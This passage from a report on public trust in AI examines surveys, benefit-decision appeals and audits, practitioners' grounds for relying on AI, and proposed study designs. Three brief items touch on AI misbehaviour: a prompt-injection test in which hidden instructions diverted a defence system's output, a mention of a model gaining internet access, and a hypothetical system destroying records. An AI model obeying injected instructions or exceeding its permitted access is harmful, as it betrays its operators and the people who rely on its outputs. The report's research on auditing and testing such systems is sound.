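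People may also not know about the safeguards they already have, in which case those safeguards can still protect them but can hardly be their reason for trusting AI. In the Melbourne study, 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, although the EU's AI Act had entered into force there a few months earlier.

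One of the study's main conclusions is that people who thought the existing rules were adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match). In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, institutional safeguards and confidence in the organisations using AI together had the strongest influence on trust. But most respondents could not have based their opinion of the rules on the rules themselves. Some probably trusted AI already and assumed that somebody had regulated it properly.

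Questions that require a trade-off are more informative. The Ada Lovelace Institute told respondents that an AI system's decisions may not always be explainable, then asked them to weigh explanations against accuracy. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important, while 62% wanted an explanation every time. The institute did not tell them how much accuracy they would lose. When the job seekers in the hiring experiment saw actual error rates, they valued a large cut in wrongful rejections more than twice as much as an explanation.

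### Using AI without trusting it

In the advanced economies that Gillespie's team surveyed, 58% of people used AI regularly but only 39% were willing to trust it, so at least 19% used it regularly without trusting it.

American polls also show AI use rising while scepticism continues. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 56% of Americans used AI every week in October, seven points more than in December 2025. Among people with an unfavourable view of AI, 35% said they used it. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Americans who use chatbots daily rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while scepticism about AI continued. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that a growing share of Americans get news from chatbots, although 57% of those who do come across inaccurate information at least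 sometimes.

People in the Melbourne study trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, security or effect on society. Someone can expect a chatbot to write a good letter and still distrust what the company does with the contents. People use AI more when a mistake would do them little harm. A third of UK residents had used a language model at least a few times to look for answers and recommendations, but only 8% had used one for guidance on matters such as legal disputes or tax.

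Among employees who use AI, 66% had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. These people may say in a survey that they are wary of AI but then act as if they trusted it completely.

Distrust also keeps few employees from using AI. Among those who never deliberately use it at work, 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used for their job, and only 12% said they did not trust them. An employer that wants more staff to use AI might therefore gain more from a useful tool than from a new safeguard.

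Benefit claimants don't have this choice. Only 18% of UK residents had heard that AI could help assess eligibility for benefits, and 59% found the idea concerning. Concern was higher among Black respondents, at 71%.

### Whether trust follows events

Warranted trust would fall after a serious failure and recover after a real improvement. The surveys give only rough evidence of whether trust changes this way, because none compares trust in a particular provider just before and just after a known incident.

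The longest comparison covers 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI at work fell in 10 of the countries. In Brazil, trust fell from 77% to 56%. Gillespie and colleagues think that people had seen chatbots make things up and had sensibly adjusted their expectations. If so, the fall was an improvement, because people's trust better matched how reliable the systems were. But people also had different products in mind in the two surveys, since few had used a chatbot like ChatGPT in 2022.

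The EU adopted its AI Act between these two surveys, so comparing them is a crude test of a new safeguard. In Germany, the share of people who thought AI regulation was adequate fell from 41% to 31%. But most of the Act's duties did not yet apply, and few people knew about it, so the drop is weak evidence of how people would respond to a law they had seen working.

American opinion of AI changed quickly in 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October, finds that more people were worried about AI moving too fast. Yet earlier that month Navigator Research had found a recovery, with favourable views rising from 42% in September to 46% on 1–5 October and unfavourable views falling from 51% to 45%. OpenAI had only just ended its pause in training after a model gained internet access, so the pause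 had evidently not caused opinion to collapse.

Some of this movement may be noise. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance could produce a difference of about four points. Net favourability (the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) swung much more among Republicans, from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September and back to +15 in October. In September several AI leaders had called for slower development, and President Trump then held a summit with technology companies. These events seem a likelier explanation than a change in AI systems, which did not become much worse and then much better in that time.

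Party loyalty can have an even larger effect on trust in government institutions. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency changed hands, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share among Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A change in the information's reliability cannot by itself explain why trust moved in opposite directions. A government body that tests AI models could gain or lose the public's trust in the same way, however good its tests are.

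### How professionals justify relying on AI

People who build software with AI have to defend their reliance on it to customers and regulators. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and government. The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else, but they had four different ways of deciding whether they could rely on a system.

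| Basis for trust | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcomes | Failures show up quickly and people can repair them | Some failures are silent, slow to appear or catastrophic |
| Engineering process | Engineers can test each part before they give the system more power | Methods for testing AI lag behind its use |
| Statistics | Someone can define and measure an acceptable range of results | Customers struggle to say what is acceptable |
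| Containment | The model can do its job without sensitive data or dangerous powers | Separate systems and controls are expensive |

A developer of airline crew-planning software relied on measured outcomes. Thousands of crew members look at each schedule and wonder why they did not get a better one, so bad results soon attract complaints. He found AI most valuable for handling disruptions as they happen, where results are visible in seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where results take weeks to appear.

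An engineer who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies relied on process. Customers wanted a vehicle that would carry out a mission at the press of a button, and he divided that goal into about 250 parts to consider carefully one by one. His colleagues once gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. It went off course during a trial, and its emergency cut-off stopped it. An architect of driver-assistance systems had a harder problem because his target was at most one failure in 100 million hours. Testing alone cannot confirm a rate that low, which is also true of flight software. "We don't have trustworthiness at all," he said of his field, except for very limited uses.

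A defence specialist took the statistical approach. He accepted variation in a model's wording if the facts were correct, and was happy for an AI agent to try 100 times until its answer came within the margin of error. This depends on a reliable check, because more attempts also make the agent more likely to find a wrong answer that passes a faulty check. In an internal test, his colleagues used hidden instructions to make the system talk about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy he could offer was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

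The head of a government digital platform preferred containment and never gave the model raw personal data. About 94% of the organisation's development staff used generative AI every day, although the policies for it were still unfinished. Containment made this use less dangerous, but it can't make an answer correct, because a model can misread a claimant's bank statement even without her name.

One software consultant told the researchers, "I don't trust AI at all," but his company uses autonomous AI agents to analyse and modernise old software. Because he distrusts the agents, he has people and automated checks validate their results. Many survey respondents also use AI that they say they distrust.

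Bosch and colleagues suggest that organisations run into problems when they give AI more authority than their checks can support, and waste money when they check far more than that authority requires. This is plausible but untested. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and did not compare failure rates, so the interviews show why these people feel justified in relying on AI but not whether they are right.

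Organisations in the study often combined several approaches. The benefits agency could do the same by using appeals and random checks to measure outcomes, testing the system before each expansion, and limiting what the model can change. A claimant would probably judge the system by her letter from the agency and what she had heard about AI in the news.

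## Studies that could settle the question

Surveys record how far people trust AI, and appeal records show how often reviewers changed a decision, but the two rarely cover the same system. The laboratory markets measured both how much buyers relied on sellers and how often sellers let them down. Researchers could take similar measurements of AI systems in real use, and American benefits agencies already collect some of the data this would require.

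### Rival predictions

If appeals, warranties and staged releases sustain warranted trust, people should rely more on systems with lower measured error rates, and providers that offer stronger remedies should make fewer errors. Trust should also fall after a failure and recover once the provider has disclosed and repaired it, but not if the provider has only apologised. If these mechanisms merely win acceptance, they should raise trust by about the same amount whatever a system's error rate.

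The last prediction needs some care, because a working appeal corrects more mistakes in a bad system than in a good one. Suppose one screening system wrongly refuses 5% of qualified people and another wrongly refuses 20%. A working appeal corrects half of these mistakes, and a token appeal, in which officers uphold every decision, corrects none.

| Qualified claimants still refused at the end | No appeal | Token appeal | Working appeal |
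|---|---|---|---|
| Good system | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Bad system | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Warranted trust should follow these percentages. The token appeal should add no trust, and the working appeal should raise trust more in the bad system than in the good one, though people should still trust the good system more. If people only want the comfort of having an appeal, both appeals should raise trust equally in both systems. The clearest test is therefore whether people come to distinguish working appeals from token ones.

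A claimant with one refusal letter cannot know which kind of appeal she has, so a fair test has to give people repeated experience with appeals or show them the results of other people's appeals.

### Auditing refusals that nobody appealed

The simplest study would recheck a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. In SNAP, the main American food-assistance programme, states already review samples of decisions to deny, suspend or end a household's benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 44.5% of these decisions had some error in the 2023 fiscal year, but the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. Many of the other errors were unclear letters, late notices or missed steps.

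The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a rate of 43.8% for 2024, with states ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia. A state whose standard letter omits required wording could make an error every time it sends that letter, so Georgia's higher rate does not necessarily mean that it refuses far more people who qualify. A study of AI decisions would have to count wrong outcomes separately from faulty paperwork.

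American unemployment insurance has an even closer match. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes how states draw random samples of denied claims every week. Each state audits 150 denials a year of each of three types: too little past work or earnings, the way the person's last job ended, and other reasons such as not being available for work. For 2024, investigators completed about 7,700 audits of each type nationally. *Workers Denied*, a brief from the American workers' rights group NELP, uses the programme's data to show that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over a ten-year period.

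The auditors also record whether the claimant appealed and the outcome, which could fill the largest gap in the existing appeal statistics. If 10% of 7,700 audited denials were improper, researchers would have 770 known mistakes. They could then estimate, to within about 3.5 percentage points, what share of those claimants had appealed.

The department also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out mistakes already corrected by the agency or on appeal. A sample report from the U.S. Department of Labor for a placeholder "State ZZ" gives an improper denial rate of 11.55% for the first type and an adjusted rate of 10.55%. In a real state, figures like these would mean that less than a tenth of the mistakes had been corrected by the time of the audit.

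Audits can miss errors when auditors have incomplete information. Investigators did not interview the claimant in about half of the completed cases, and they check only the issue that led to the denial. If the AI system misread a document and the investigator relies on the system's summary, the audit will miss the error. Auditors of AI decisions would need the original documents and a record of which model version handled each claim.

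Audits also don't measure trust, so the benefits agency could survey a random sample of claimants in each district at the same time and check whether trust is higher where the audited error rate is lower. Because districts differ in many other ways, it would be more useful to compare trust within a district before and after the model's accuracy changes.

### Working and token appeals

An experimenter can control an AI system's accuracy directly. Participants could do a paid task with known right answers, such as classifying documents, while the system decides who has earned a bonus. The experimenter would randomly assign each person to an accurate or an inaccurate system, with no appeal, a token appeal or a working one. After every few rounds, participants would choose between accepting the system's next decisions and taking a smaller, guaranteed payment. The smallest guaranteed payment they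 would take measures how much they rely on the system when their own money is at stake.

Existing studies each cover part of this design. The hiring experiment varied the error rate but did not tell applicants how often appeals succeeded. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust in it. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), by Malin Eiband and colleagues, tested a different token safeguard, an empty explanation. Participants who got one from a nutrition recommender reported about as much trust as those who got a real explanation. That study had only 30 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the participants had little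 to lose from bad dietary advice.

Losing a bonus in a laboratory study is very different from losing the rent money. But researchers could not ethically give real claimants a sham appeal, so its effects probably have to be studied in the laboratory. An agency could still randomise which honest information claimants see, for instance by telling only some of them how often its appeals succeed.

### Introducing a safeguard in random order

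The agency could test whether a safeguard improves conduct by running a stepped-wedge trial, in which it introduces the safeguard in a few offices at a time, in random order. Every office eventually gets the safeguard, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Throughout the trial, the agency would recheck a random sample of refusals in every office. It could not rely on appeal results, because a new right of appeal changes who appeals.

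The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over benefits, ran something similar without planning it as research. Staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error, so the judge could correct it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared outcomes across nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed again or how often the higher court sent cases back.

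This result should worry anyone who expects human review to fix AI decisions. Ho and colleagues blame the programme's design, because the Board's target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors: an office that recorded more mistakes looked less accurate. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later found that the Board still checked a random sample every month but had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

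The study compared reviewed and unreviewed drafts from the same Board, so it could not show whether the prospect of review made judges more careful with every draft. A trial that introduces review office by office could detect that effect. With AI, however, all the offices may use the same model. If appeals in the first few offices lead the supplier to fix a fault, the offices that don't yet have appeals get the fix at the same time, and the trial underestimates the benefit of appeals. The agency could avoid this by keeping the waiting offices on the old version, but it would then be knowingly leaving a fault in place. For a warranty, researchers could randomise across suppliers instead, if they could find enough of them.

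### How many cases a study needs

Suppose the agency wants to know whether a new appeal right cuts wrongful refusals from 10% of all refusals to 8%. The number of rechecked refusals it needs in each group, with and without the right, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.08. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 refusals in each group. At £10 a recheck, the whole study costs about £64,000.

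A null result would also be informative. If the study found a 10% error rate in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the agency could reasonably conclude that the new right had not lowered the error rate by two points.

The calculation assumes that the agency randomises individual claims. If it randomises offices, it has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rechecks per office and ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between offices. If ρ is 0.01, offices' true error rates here typically differ from the average by about three points. With 160 rechecks per office, the multiplier is then 2.6, so each group needs about 8,300 rechecks, spread over 52 offices. A stepped-wedge trial may need fewer because it also compares each office with its own past.

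The table applies the formula for individual claims to other changes.

| Fall in the error rate | Rechecks needed in each group | Errors expected in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 9% | 13,500 | 2,560 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 580 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 65 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 70 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 2 million | 47 million | 70 |

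The last column shows why no feasible study of this kind can settle the question for catastrophes. To show that a safeguard halves the rate of some failure, researchers have to observe about 70 of those failures, however rare they are. An agency testing whether a warranty helps can tolerate 70 misread bank statements, but not 70 incidents in which the system destroys the payment records. Researchers can count near misses instead, such as breaches of containment, but then they have to assume that whatever prevents near misses also prevents disasters.

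### Insurance claims and earlier test scores

Insurers that test AI systems before covering them will eventually know which systems caused losses. If the systems that scored better on the tests lead to fewer and smaller claims, buyers and regulators would have a reason to rely on those tests. Insurers could also check whether providers that offer stronger warranties have fewer failures.

Car safety offers a precedent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by American car insurers, compared its side-impact crash tests with deaths on the road. In 2011 it reported that drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". But a car keeps much the same body for years, while an AI provider may replace its model several times during one policy.

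If 2% of low-scoring systems and 1% of high-scoring ones lead to a claim each year, then by the same formula researchers would need about 2,300 years of cover in each group to detect the difference. An insurer with 500 AI policies would need about nine years to collect that much, and hardly any of the models it tested at the start would still be in use. Insurers could get an answer sooner by pooling their data.

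The data would also leave out the worst systems, because insurers refuse to cover them. Insurers may require extra safeguards for the weaker systems they do accept, which would reduce claims and make the original test look less useful than it was. Each insurer would therefore have to record which systems it refused and what conditions it set.

### Use and trust around an incident

Researchers can also ask the same users every week, before and after a failure, how much they trust each provider. They would combine the answers with records of how much these people use each one. Users of rival providers would serve as the comparison group, since general news about AI affects them too.

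A study needs the dates of the failure, the disclosure and the repair. For example, the June breach of the Australian health portal could not have affected trust before September, when the government found out. If trust falls at the disclosure and recovers only after outsiders confirm a repair, people are responding to evidence. If it recovers just as quickly without any repair, they have probably forgotten the failure.

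*Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Rüdiger Bachmann, Gabriel Ehrlich and colleagues, is an example of such a study. It found that after the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, American sales of other German cars also fell, as did public sentiment towards their makers. Buyers seem to have judged the companies partly by nationality, at a time when they had little way of knowing which others had cheated. An AI company with a good record could likewise lose customers because of a competitor's failure, which would give it less reason to invest in that record.

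Researchers can't schedule an incident, so they have to start the weekly survey before they know what the incident will be. Real incidents also coincide with other news. A provider might disclose a breach in the same week that it launches a better model, and use might rise even as trust falls. Usage figures would not show a loss of trust among business customers with long contracts or benefit claimants with no choice, because both groups would keep using the system.

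### Who holds the data

Government agencies hold the decisions and appeal files, AI providers hold the usage logs and incident reports, and insurers hold the claims, and each has some reason not to share them. According to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, no outside researchers had access to the veterans' appeals data before Ho and colleagues' study. Privacy rules can also make published data useless for such studies. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, KFF counted at least 5,881 appeals to outside reviewers but could not calculate how often the insurers' decisions stood, because the government withholds small numbers.

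The strongest general right of access is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can get data already publicly accessible on a service. Vetted researchers, who must also belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge, can apply to a national regulator for data that is not public. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives moderation records as an example of such non-public data. Researchers could use these records to audit removals that nobody appealed.

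The research has to be about "systemic risks" in the EU or what the company does about them. These risks include harm to freedom of expression, so a study of wrongly removed posts should qualify. A study of benefit refusals would not, because an agency's supplier is neither a platform nor a search engine.

Access has been slow. The second route opened in late October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One team applied on the first day and got a refusal almost four months later, according to its account in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). It had failed five of the seven criteria, even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process. A speaker at a September conference said that regulators had not yet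 approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using this kind of access to study Google. The accounts conflict, but at best very few researchers have gained access.

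OpenAI's duties under Article 40 begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect them to cover ChatGPT's search function, but it is unclear how far they extend to the ordinary chats most people use ChatGPT for. Companies that buy a model to screen job applicants or benefit claims fall outside these rules.

A benefits agency can require access in its contract with the supplier, without waiting for legislation. The contract could require the supplier to log every decision with its model version, keep old versions available so that auditors can rerun past claims, and report incidents by a fixed deadline. The agency could then let outside researchers study the records in a secure facility, provided that no names or addresses leave the building.

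### Results that should change minds

Two results would weaken the case that institutions can sustain warranted trust. The first is that participants with plenty of experience rely on a system with a token appeal as much as on one with a working appeal. The second is that a large enough trial finds no fall in errors among decisions that nobody appealed. With the second result, appeals might still help the individuals who make them, but they would not be improving the system.

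Sceptics who think appeals, service guarantees and graduated release only win acceptance should change their minds if people stop using bad systems, but keep using good ones, once they can see the results of audits and appeals. The sceptics would also be wrong to think these mechanisms don't improve conduct if offices or suppliers randomly assigned stronger remedies went on to make fewer mistakes.

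People who demand a proof before anyone relies on an AI system have good reason to ignore most of these results where a failure would be catastrophic. For ordinary benefit decisions, it is fair to compare the AI system with the offices people already depend on, which also wrongly refuse many people, as the unemployment audits show. If repeated audits showed that an AI system with working appeals left far fewer people wrongly refused in every group of claimants, it would be hard to justify keeping the old system until someone produced a proof.

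A rise in reported trust should not change anyone's mind by itself, because both sides predict it. If the studies show that a safeguard cuts errors but has no effect on trust, the agency should still keep it, because claimants benefit from correct decisions whether or not they notice the improvement.
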